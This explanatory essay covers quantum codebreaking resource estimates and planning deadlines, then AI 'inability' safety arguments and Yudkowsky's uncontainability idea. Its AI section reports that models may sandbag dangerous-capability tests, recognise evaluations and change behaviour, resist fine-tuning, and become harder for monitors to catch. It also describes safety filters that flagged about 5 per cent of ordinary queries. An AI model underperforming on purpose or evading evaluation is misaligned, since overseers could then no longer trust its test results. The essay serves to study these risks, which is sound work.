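Shor turned factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. For example, when successive powers of 2 are divided by 1,649, the number that illustrated the quadratic sieve, the remainders begin 2, 4, 8. The 48th power leaves a remainder of 1, and the sequence then repeats. The 24th power, halfway through the cycle, leaves 290, so 290² must leave 1. Therefore 1,649 divides 290² − 1, which equals 289 × 291. The largest number that divides both 289 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 is 17 × 97. Some numbers don't work in place of 2, but Gidney and Ekerå (2019) note in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that at least half do, so anyone who fails can try another.

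An ordinary computer can find a cycle of 48 steps by listing them. For the 617-digit numbers that RSA uses, the length of the cycle may have hundreds of digits, which is too many steps to list. A quantum computer can calculate the remainders for an enormous range of powers at once, in superposition. Reading the result directly would give only one random remainder, so the algorithm first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel except at values related to the length of the cycle. An ordinary computer can then work out the length from the quantum computer's output. In attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography, the repeating pattern is in sums of points, and it reveals the private key.

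### Physical and logical qubits

Correcting errors would take up most of the machine's resources. Designers usually assume that a physical qubit, a piece of hardware, will go wrong about once in every thousand operations. Factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number takes billions of operations, so an uncorrected machine would fail almost immediately. Engineers therefore plan to combine many physical qubits into each logical qubit, the error-corrected unit that the algorithm uses. In the surface code, the best-understood method, a logical qubit is a square patch of physical qubits on a grid. The machine keeps comparing neighbouring qubits in the patch, which exposes errors without reading the data. Larger patches make logical errors much rarer if the hardware's error rate is below a certain threshold, but more common if it is above.

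A resource estimate is a calculation of how large such a machine would have to be and how long it would run. For his estimate in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, assumes a square grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. He also assumes that one operation in 1,000 goes wrong, a round of error checks takes a microsecond, and the control electronics react in ten microseconds.

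His algorithm needs about 1,400 logical qubits. Most of them, 1,280, sit idle for long periods, so he packs them densely, at 430 physical qubits each. The other 131 are in active use and take 1,352 each. A separate workspace prepares for the most resource-intensive operation, the Toffoli gate, which flips one bit if two others are both 1. The workspace takes 170,352 physical qubits, which brings the total to 897,864. Each run would take about 12 hours, and finding the factors would take nine or ten runs on average, or about five days.

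Longer keys would not help much against a quantum computer, though they are the remedy against faster ordinary computers. By Gidney's figures, breaking a 4,096-bit key instead of one half that length would take roughly twice as many logical qubits and only six times as many Toffoli gates.

Such an estimate shows that a machine of a certain size would be enough if the assumptions hold, but not that a smaller machine would fail. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) note in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* that estimates across the field describe the best known attacks and do not guarantee a minimum. Anyone reassured by a large estimate was therefore assuming that nobody would find a better design.

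### From a billion qubits to 22,593

People have found better designs many times. *Surface codes* (2012) estimated that the machine would need about a billion physical qubits, and explained that designers could shorten the running time by making the machine larger. Gidney and the mathematician Martin Ekerå cut the estimate to 20 million in 2019, and Gidney cut it to under a million in 2025.

Three designs from 2026 give much lower estimates by assuming different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) links qubits that are not neighbours, so one block of hardware can protect several logical qubits together. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses single atoms that are held in beams of light and moved around during the calculation. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo,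 Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses superconducting circuits built so that one of the two main kinds of error, the accidental switch between 0 and 1, almost never happens.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-days | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Surface codes*, 2012 | 1 billion | 1.1 days | 1,100 | Grid with links between neighbours; 0.1% errors; 1-microsecond checks |
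| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6 | Same, with slower control electronics |
| Gidney, May 2025 | 897,864 | 5 days | 4.5 | Same as 2019 |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month | 3 | Links between distant qubits; 0.1% errors; 1-microsecond checks |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | about 102,000 | 97 days | 10 | Movable atoms; 0.1% errors; 1-millisecond checks |
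| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 | Cat qubits; 0.05% errors of one kind, almost none of the other |

The first three rows do form a trend, because they assume nearly the same hardware. The number of qubits fell about a thousandfold in 13 years, entirely because of better algorithms and error correction. Between 2019 and 2025, a new algorithm cut the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400, a factor of 4.4. Denser storage and a smaller workspace contributed roughly another factor of five. The longer running time explains little of the difference, since a slower design by Gidney and Ekerå took six days and still needed 16 million qubits.

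According to Gidney, researchers widely assumed that factoring an n-bit number took at least n logical qubits, because the machine seemed to need room to store an n-bit number. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher got round this limit by working with remainders from division by thousands of small primes. They handled the primes one at a time and kept only an approximate running total, which reduced the requirement to little more than n/2 qubits. Their method used about 1,000 times as many operations as earlier ones, but Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* explains that Gidney then reduced this increase to about a factor of two.

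Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. Webster and colleagues changed those assumptions nine months later. Their result depends heavily on speed as well as on the extra links. If each round of error checks takes a millisecond instead of a microsecond, and the error rate stays the same, their design needs 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month. Cain and colleagues accept the slower speed, which suits hardware that uses atoms as qubits. They describe machines with only 11,000 to 14,000 qubits that could factor the same number but would take decades.

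The six rows do not all describe the same kind of machine, so the last three do not continue the trend of the first three. Multiplying qubits by days is a fairer measure of total effort. On that measure, Gidney's 2025 design takes only slightly less effort than the 2019 design, and the atomic design takes more than either. But the number of qubits is still the better guide to when the first machine might exist, because an intelligence agency that badly wanted one key would probably wait 97 days for it.

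### Elliptic curves

Elliptic-curve keys are easier targets for a quantum computer than RSA keys because they are much shorter, typically 256 bits. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that breaking one would take 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits, about as many as Gidney estimates for RSA, but only 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates instead of 6.5 billion.

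| Estimate for a 256-bit curve | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Grid, as in Gidney's estimate |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | about 26,000 | 10 days | Movable atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 29,588 | about 1 hour | Cat qubits |

Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, kept their circuits secret to avoid helping attackers. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof that lets anyone check that a circuit of the stated size exists without seeing it. But by June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) had presented an open design with about 1.5 per cent more qubits and slightly fewer gates.

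### What AI contributed in autumn 2026

Circuit design suits AI systems because a program can automatically check each proposal and count its qubits and gates. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents improved the circuit for adding two points on Bitcoin's elliptic curve. Entrants tried to minimise the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By late July they had cut this score by 86 per cent, from 10.75 billion to 1.5 billion. Google's secret circuit had already scored about 3 billion, so the gain over the best earlier work was closer to a factor of two. Even that comparison is rough, because the two circuits do slightly different jobs.

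In October, researchers from Anthropic, Harvard and the quantum computing company QuEra had Claude Mythos 5 redesign eight quantum routines. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* reports that one of its elliptic-curve circuits used 17 times fewer gates than the smallest previous design, but 12 per cent more qubits. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* notes that other earlier designs already used fewer gates, but needed many more qubits. The model found a better trade-off between gates and qubits, but did not make the whole attack 17 times faster.

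The largest reduction for RSA came in November. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used a language model to reorganise the whole calculation so that up to 24 of the small primes share work that Gidney's version repeats for each one. One of their circuits needs 0.98 billion Toffoli gates, less than a sixth of Gidney's total, but it uses 2,433 logical qubits where his uses about 1,400. On the hardware Gidney assumed, it would need a larger machine but finish sooner. Some of the circuit's possible errors occur only about once in ten billion cases, too rarely for random testing to establish that it was reliable, so Li and colleagues calculated upper bounds on those errors instead.

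These savings are real and came within about three months of each other. They are not limited to codebreaking, as CIOL's *Google DeepMind Uses Gemini Agents to Cut Quantum Computing Costs* describes similar savings for simulations in chemistry and fusion. But all of these circuits would need a machine with hundreds or thousands of reliable logical qubits.

### The machines that exist

Żarski and colleagues put current devices at a few hundred to a few thousand physical qubits, with error rates that limit what they can do. A sceptic can fairly say that the estimates have fallen mostly through theoretical work. When Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo wrote *Brace for impact* (2025), nobody had run Shor's algorithm from start to finish on even a tiny ordinary elliptic curve.

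Each of the smaller designs also depends on something that nobody has demonstrated. In Webster and colleagues' machine, qubits need links to as many as ten others, some of them far away. Babbush and colleagues object that no superconducting device has managed even seven such links per qubit, and that nobody has shown how to process the error checks quickly enough. They consider half a million qubits on a simple grid more feasible than 100,000 with these connections. (Google builds grids, so it has an interest in that conclusion, just as the companies behind the three smaller designs have an interest in theirs.)

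Experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms at once, but the largest error-corrected calculations with atoms have used about 500, and each round of checks took several milliseconds instead of one. The cat-qubit design needs qubits that go about 100 years without accidentally switching between 0 and 1, far longer than any measured so far. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that an extra layer of error correction would reduce that requirement to about an hour but double the machine's size to 45,000 qubits.

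Even Gidney's more cautious assumptions are slightly optimistic. Google said in 2025 that its qubits had a somewhat higher error rate than the estimate assumes, and a machine with 900,000 qubits would be roughly a thousand times the size of the largest comparable devices at the time.

These are good reasons to doubt that the machine will arrive in the next year or two, but weaker reasons to doubt that it will ever arrive. Nobody could find a trigger for the hafnium bomb, whereas experimenters have already made error correction work below the threshold on a small scale. The remaining problems are mostly size, speed and reliability. They can take decades to solve, and some solutions never become affordable, but these problems aren't grounds for a planner to mark the machine "impossible".

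Planners also can't be sure how much warning they would get. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues published a series of practice problems, from a 6-bit curve up to Bitcoin's 256-bit one, so that the public could track the progress of quantum computers. In their scenarios, a quantum computer breaks the 256-bit curve between 2027 and 2033. Babbush and colleagues doubt that the series would give enough warning. They expect progress to come in jumps as engineers overcome successive obstacles to scaling, and the last obstacle may be overcome before anyone tries the smaller problems. Their circuits need about 4.5 logical qubits for each bit of the key, so a 256-bit curve takes only eight times as many as a 32-bit one. They also expect the leading groups to stop publishing such demonstrations.

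If Babbush and colleagues are right, the absence of a public demonstration is poor evidence of safety. But their argument makes the threat hard to test, since even a decade without a demonstration would be consistent with it. Planners can still track progress that every design needs, such as growth in the number of logical qubits that survive long calculations. If that progress stalls for a long time, they should lower their estimate of the danger.

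### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, found a way to plan without knowing exactly when the machine will arrive. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until somebody can break it. The last message under the old encryption goes out y years from now and has to stay secret for another x years, so it needs protection until x + y years from now. The old encryption protects it only until z. If

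x + y > z

the defence is already late.

The inequality matters today because an adversary can record encrypted traffic and decrypt it later. Google calls this "store now, decrypt later". Replacing the encryption protects future messages but not the copies the adversary already holds.

Suppose a hospital starts replacing its encryption at the end of 2026, takes eight years to finish, and has to keep its patients' records private for 25 years. If a machine that can break the old encryption appears at the end of 2040, 14 years after the work starts, then x + y is 33 years, far more than 14. The last vulnerable record leaves the hospital in 2034 and should stay secret until 2059, but the machine can read it 19 years before that. Even an instant replacement would be too late for some records, because anything recorded since the end of 2015 will still be sensitive in 2040. The hospital should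 still hurry, because each year it saves protects a year's worth of records.

A shop whose payment data stays sensitive for only three years is in a better position. If it also needs eight years to migrate, x + y is 11, and it has three years to spare. But if the machine arrives in 2033, at the end of Dallaire-Demers and colleagues' range, z is only seven and the shop is four years late.

Nobody knows z, but a planner needs only the chance that it is less than x + y. If the shop's owner thinks there is a 15 per cent chance of a suitable machine within 11 years, then by that estimate there is the same chance that the shop is already late. The hospital needs the chance for the next 33 years, which is surely much higher. The two could therefore be right to act at different speeds even if they agreed completely about quantum computers.

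Digital signatures are different because a signature forged on a future machine can't be used to take over a computer today. The risk depends on how long people will keep trusting the key. A car sold in 2030 may check its software updates against a key fixed in its hardware. If the car stays on the road for 15 years, that key has to resist forgery until 2045. Google therefore counts keys fixed in hardware among the urgent cases, even though there is no secret traffic to record.

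Mosca's inequality also doesn't account for how many keys the first machines could break. Gidney's machine would take five days over each RSA key, so it could break only about 73 a year. Many web connections use a fresh key each time, and an attacker would have to break each one separately. The early victims would be people with secrets worth several days of the world's most valuable computer, and the owners of long-lived signature keys that unlock many things at once. Elliptic curves offer less of this protection, because Babbush and colleagues' machine would take 18 to 23 minutes a key and could break more than 20,000 a year.

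### Deadlines

NIST's draft plan would discourage the use of RSA and elliptic curves at today's common strengths after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. Long and colleagues cite separate US government guidance that sensitive federal systems should replace their digital signatures by 2031. Google has set a deadline of 2029 and already uses ML-KEM to protect traffic in Chrome and inside the company. Żarski and colleagues find that organisations can now replace key exchange, the part exposed to attackers who record traffic now to decrypt later, with little overhead. Signatures and small devices with slow radio links are harder to convert.

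None of these dates is a forecast that the machine will exist by then. Gidney does not expect a sufficiently large quantum computer by 2030, but he supports NIST's timetable because, in his words, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." The record of his own field supports that preference, since a planner who relied on the 2019 estimate of 20 million qubits would have lost most of their safety margin by 2025 even if the hardware had not improved.

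If the machine never arrives, meeting the deadlines will have taken a great deal of engineering work and made many messages longer. The replacements could also fail, as SIKE did, although a system that uses old and new encryption together stays secure unless both fail. These drawbacks are large but limited, and organisations can spread the work over years of ordinary upgrades. An organisation that moves too late, however, cannot protect traffic that others have already recorded. This difference justifies starting with the secrets that must be kept longest, even for someone who thinks a quantum computer is unlikely before 2040, but it does not justify scrapping every working device in a hurry.

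The events of December 2026 added another reason to move early. In Mosca's inequality, z is the time until anyone can break the encryption by any method, not only with a quantum computer. If Valsorda is right about elliptic curves, ordinary computers may break the encryption before quantum computers do. Organisations that had already adopted post-quantum encryption to guard against a future quantum computer would then be protected against an attack they had not planned for.

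## How safe is it to assume that an AI model cannot do something?

An AI model is easier to study than a quantum computer that hasn't been built yet, because its developer can test it before anyone else uses it. Developers train models on huge amounts of data instead of programming each skill, so they have to find out by experiment what a new model can do. If it fails to help with a biological weapon in these tests, for example, they may conclude that it lacks the skill and leave that harm out of the threat model. An argument that an AI system is safe because it lacks the skill to do a particular harm is called an inability argument.

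### Five claims behind a "cannot"

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) gave the argument from inability its fullest early statement in *Safety Cases*. They proposed that AI developers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm, before releasing it. Six British industries already used such cases. They expected developers to argue first that the system was unable to cause such harm. Once a system might be capable of causing a catastrophe, its developer would have to argue instead that restrictions would prevent one, that the system would reliably behave well, or that trustworthy AI advisers had judged it safe.

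An inability argument starts with a red team, a group of people who think like attackers and list the ways the model or its users could cause a catastrophe. Testing these directly would be dangerous, so the team designs a harmless substitute for each, called a proxy task. For a biological weapon, the proxy task might be to answer more than half of a set of questions on the subject correctly. For a model that might earn money and copy itself across the internet, it might be to open an account on a website that pays for small online jobs.

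Five claims must hold before the developer can conclude anything from a failure. A model that fails the proxy task must also be unable to do the real task. It must fail even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on the task. The fine-tuning must be good enough to bring out any skill the model has. The model must remain incapable for as long as it is in use, and the red team must be about as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies. If each claim is 95 per cent likely to be true given that the others are, the whole argument is only 77 per cent likely to be sound. If any claim is false, the developer can no longer cite the tests as proof that the model is safe, although it may still be safe.

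*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also expected early safety cases to rely on models being unable to do dangerous things, and this approach to stop working as models improved. The reason Clymer and colleagues gave is that a system able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous skills on a red team's list, such as supporting itself online.

Developers have since used inability arguments to show that a model needs no further protection, even when they may already treat it as dangerous in some respects. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy sets out a series of capability thresholds, each of which calls for stronger safeguards. When the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it judged that the model had not reached the policy's second threshold for biological weapons.

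### What a failed test leaves open

One success proves that a model can do a task, but the strength of a failure as evidence depends on how likely the test was to reveal the skill. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous skill. If the test would reveal the skill 99 times out of 100 when the model has it, a failure cuts that chance to about 0.4 per cent. If the test would reveal it only 60 times out of 100, the chance after a failure is still about 15 per cent.

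Tests can miss a skill because the testers prompted the model poorly. Clymer and colleagues note that language models sometimes perform much better with careful prompting. The AI attack on seven-round AES, for example, came only after researchers pressed a reluctant model to try.

A model's abilities also depend on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools, breaks up its work and lets it check the results. According to techUK, an industry body summarising a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, models that can search or run code are increasingly useful for parts of biological design. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a rough estimate that, in predicting world events, models with scaffolding are about nine months ahead of the same kind of model without it, though several people in the field thought the true gap was larger. If the gap is similar for dangerous skills, testing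 a model without scaffolding shows roughly what a skilled user could already do with a scaffolded model released nine months earlier. Scaffolding also keeps improving after a model is released, so tests done before release can't cover tools built later.

Fine-tuning is meant to make up for poor prompting. The red team does the task itself, records how, and trains the model on the recordings. If the model still fails, that is much stronger evidence that it can't do the task than a failed prompt would be. But Clymer and colleagues point out that the model might be able to do the task in a way the recordings don't show, or might need more examples than the team supplied. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model whenever it succeeds. They consider failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence, because the method does little to make a model explore intelligently,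 and a model that never happens to succeed gets no reward to learn from.

### One success or a hundred?

Test scores also don't distinguish what a model can do at its best from how consistently it does it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately, testing 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants. The least reliable model could solve nearly 99 per cent of the groups when allowed several tries, but only about 19 per cent consistently.

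Kelly and colleagues started from easy questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these percentages are not typical of all easy questions. The gap between the two ways of scoring still matters for threat models. Someone who relies on a model needs to know how often it fails, but someone defending against it usually needs to know whether it can ever succeed, because an attacker who can recognise a success can discard the failures.

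Suppose a model finds a way into a computer system on 2 per cent of its attempts. An evaluator who lets it try ten times will see ten failures about 82 per cent of the time, and may well conclude that the model cannot break in. An attacker who lets it try 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of getting in. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one success, the evaluator would need 149 attempts.

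A model's unreliability protects people when an attacker can't retry or can't tell success from failure. If the model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, a 100-step plan will work only 37 per cent of the time. If a computer can check each step, as it can in most hacking, the attacker can repeat the failed ones. Mistakes in making a weapon are harder to correct this way, because they may stay hidden until the end and each attempt uses up time and materials.

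### Models that recognise a test

All this assumes the model is trying to do well. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report warned that a model might do this on tests of dangerous skills, either because a person told it to or by its own choice. A model with aims its developer didn't intend could improve its chances of release by looking weak.

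The same report said that Anthropic's models had recognised some tests and changed their behaviour, and that they may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does, so Anthropic had investigators examine the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that they found such signs in 43 per cent of the transcripts from automated behaviour tests, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't say how much the choices changed, or whether for better or worse.

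It isn't obvious whether tests make models look better or worse than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to speculating about a test's purpose obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so those tests made the models look worse than they were. The results were still informative, because models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

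These findings from Anthropic and OpenAI concern how models behave, and they don't show any model hiding a dangerous skill. But even a modest chance of sandbagging weakens an inability argument, because a model that fails deliberately could keep doing so however many times the developer repeats the test. Detecting sandbagging may also be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. Fine-tuning should help, since it trains the model to do the task even if it would otherwise have chosen not to, but Clymer and colleagues warn that a sufficiently advanced model might be able to resist fine-tuning too.

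### How forecasters did

A developer who is right about what today's model cannot do still has to decide when to test again and how soon to prepare stronger safeguards, and both decisions depend on a forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
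|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
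| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

In August 2025, Todd forecast that models would reach 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030, which was more bullish than most forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world politics, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Of the groups Todd scored, it was mostly the heads of AI companies who overestimated progress, and only slightly. Advances they promised within six months generally took six to 18 months.

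Anyone who relied on the typical forecast to decide when a skill would become a threat would therefore have prepared too late. But the six mistakes in the table are not independent. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Forecasters who expected progress to slow down were wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at once.

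Some forecasts were better. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey about AI progress in 2025 and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, against an actual score of 40.7. The median was higher than Todd's own forecast for a year later. The survey's one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. This is worrying for defenders because hacking was the most dangerous skill involved. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, which can come long after high test scores.

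Todd also points out that when scores grow at a steady percentage rate, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. A model that scores 2 per cent on a dangerous task is only five doublings away from 64 per cent. If the next model scores 4 per cent, its developer may report a negligible change, even though it is one of those five doublings.

### Acting before the answer is known

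In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. Its policy required these safeguards if a model could give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold. Anthropic had determined this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but couldn't yet do so for Opus 4.

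Under an ordinary inability argument, a doubtful result is a reason to release the model, because nobody has shown that it is dangerous, but under Anthropic's rule the same result was a reason to protect it. The company added classifiers, separate programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block help with such weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the classifiers.

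Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started preparing while Sonnet 3.7 was its latest model, because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. Acting early also gave its staff time to find faults in the safeguards before anyone's safety depended on them. And Anthropic could remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

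Even this decision relied on an inability argument. Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for the next level of protection above ASL-3, so it was still trusting its tests to show that Opus 4 lacked the more dangerous capabilities that would require that level.

### Can anything be ruled out?

A rule that requires safeguards whenever a danger can't be ruled out would, taken literally, cover every model ever made, because no number of failed tests proves that a model lacks a skill. Developers have erred on the side of caution before. OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write passable paragraphs, because it didn't know what people might do with it. *Claude Mythos*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, calls that concern reasonable at the time, although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

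Safeguards also inconvenience people who mean no harm. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters reacted to roughly 5 per cent of ordinary queries, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions went to a weaker model. Mowshowitz still defends the filters, arguing that without them Anthropic would not have released the stronger model to the public, and users would have had the weaker one for every query.

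A margin of safety answers much of the objection. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing both a dangerous task and easier versions of it. If a model can't find a known flaw in a short program, it is probably a long way from breaking into a company's network unaided. By this standard, a developer could clear GPT-2 today without absolute proof, much as the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere could rely on a large gap in temperature. The margin has to be wide enough to absorb better prompting and scaffolding. If scaffolding adds as much capability as nine months of progress and the developer tests every six months, a model that seems a year short of a dangerous skill has too small a margin.

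A margin is only useful if someone has said how wide it must be. In one of Anthropic's exercises for Mythos 5.2, which involved viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet none of the reports scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hadn't crossed the second biological threshold, but objects that Anthropic never said what result would have meant that it had. He doubts that the method would catch a real step change in advance. His criticism is fair, because if each model is only a little better than the last, a developer with no fixed cutoff can judge every one of them to be below the threshold.

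Repeated tests deal with changes that happen after release. Clymer and colleagues propose that a safety case should expire after a limited period, like a licence, and that the developer should then have to make it again. Between tests, the developer can watch for advances in scaffolding and withdraw the model if one makes it dangerous. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls the weights, so slowing down a thief is very useful. Anthropic has begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice.

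A developer can also limit who uses a model whose abilities are uncertain or clearly dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to cybersecurity firms, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. But limits on access also depend on assumptions about what is possible. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some tests developers had assumed were isolated had a live internet connection.

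A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these remedies. Anyone can then fine-tune the model, add new scaffolding or strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The margin of safety has to cover every improvement users will ever make, so a test result that justifies a six-month trial with selected customers may be far too weak to justify publishing the weights.

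## Can anyone predict what a far more capable AI could invent?

Developers can test what a model does today, but not what a much more capable successor might invent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people could misjudge such an AI's plans even after seeing them. If he is right, even the most careful threat model for a very capable AI will have gaps.

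Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on a website that hosts many of Yudkowsky's ideas, illustrates the argument with the problem of cooling a hot house. Somebody in the eleventh century might think of running river water over nearby surfaces. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then lets the fluid expand and turn cold indoors. The eleventh-century person wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a motor, and so couldn't tell from a blueprint that the machine would work.

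Yudkowsky calls an agent "strongly" uncontainable when it knows facts that other people don't and can use them in plans those people wouldn't expect to work. A chess computer is unpredictable in a weaker sense. Anyone who could have predicted every move of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, could have played as well as it did. But its opponents knew the rules, so they knew which moves were possible. According to Arbital, a program can also surprise people without being cleverer than they are, if it searches among options they find hard to explore.

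### Unknown laws and overlooked consequences

Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect strong uncontainability. First, people only partly understand some domains, especially human psychology, where past discoveries have often been surprising. Second, people in the twentieth century could do things that people in the tenth could not have foreseen, although both had the same kind of brain. He asks why the present generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe.

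He also gives reasons for doubt. Chemists know the rules of chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The absence of aliens on Earth is weak evidence that even the most advanced agents cannot travel faster than light, because their absence would be harder to explain if they could. Extra intelligence is also useless in a small enough domain. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, unless the player can act outside the game.

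The appeal to history is weaker than it looks, because scientists discovered most of the laws that govern everyday matter during those thousand years. Physicists knew nearly all of them by about 1930, and inventions such as the transistor and the laser came from using them in new ways. A modern engineer can therefore calculate a limit that applies to every future air conditioner. To pump heat out of a room at 20°C when it is 35°C outside, it must do at least 51 joules of work for every 1,000 joules of heat it removes.

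Knowing a physical law doesn't reveal every way of working within it. In 2014, engineers at Stanford University cooled a surface to nearly 5°C below the surrounding air, in direct sunlight and without any power. Its coating reflects sunlight and gives off infrared light at wavelengths that pass through the atmosphere into space. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for moving heat to somewhere warmer, but this heat flows to somewhere colder. The engineers needed no new physics, so a defender who is sure of the laws still has to worry about consequences of them that nobody has worked out.

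### Circuits that used more than their wiring

Some of the clearest experimental evidence of such surprises comes from simple search programs with no knowledge of physics. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The algorithm tests a population of designs, favours the best, and mixes and randomly alters them to produce the next generation. The circuit had to tell a 1,000-hertz tone from a 10,000-hertz one, using only 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. Many people thought this was impossible. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, but one cycle of the tones lasted roughly 100,000 times as long.

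The program began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a complete circuit. It loaded every design onto the real chip and scored it by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit distinguished the two tones perfectly. The whole run took two to three weeks and tested about 250,000 of some 10⁵⁴² possible designs.

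Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that only 32 did. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them still made the circuit work less well. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Chip designers normally restrict how the parts of a circuit interact so that they can understand each part separately. The genetic algorithm scored only the output, so it could use interactions that a designer would have excluded.

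The resulting circuit was fragile. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range of laboratory temperatures during the run, but made errors when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, although another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

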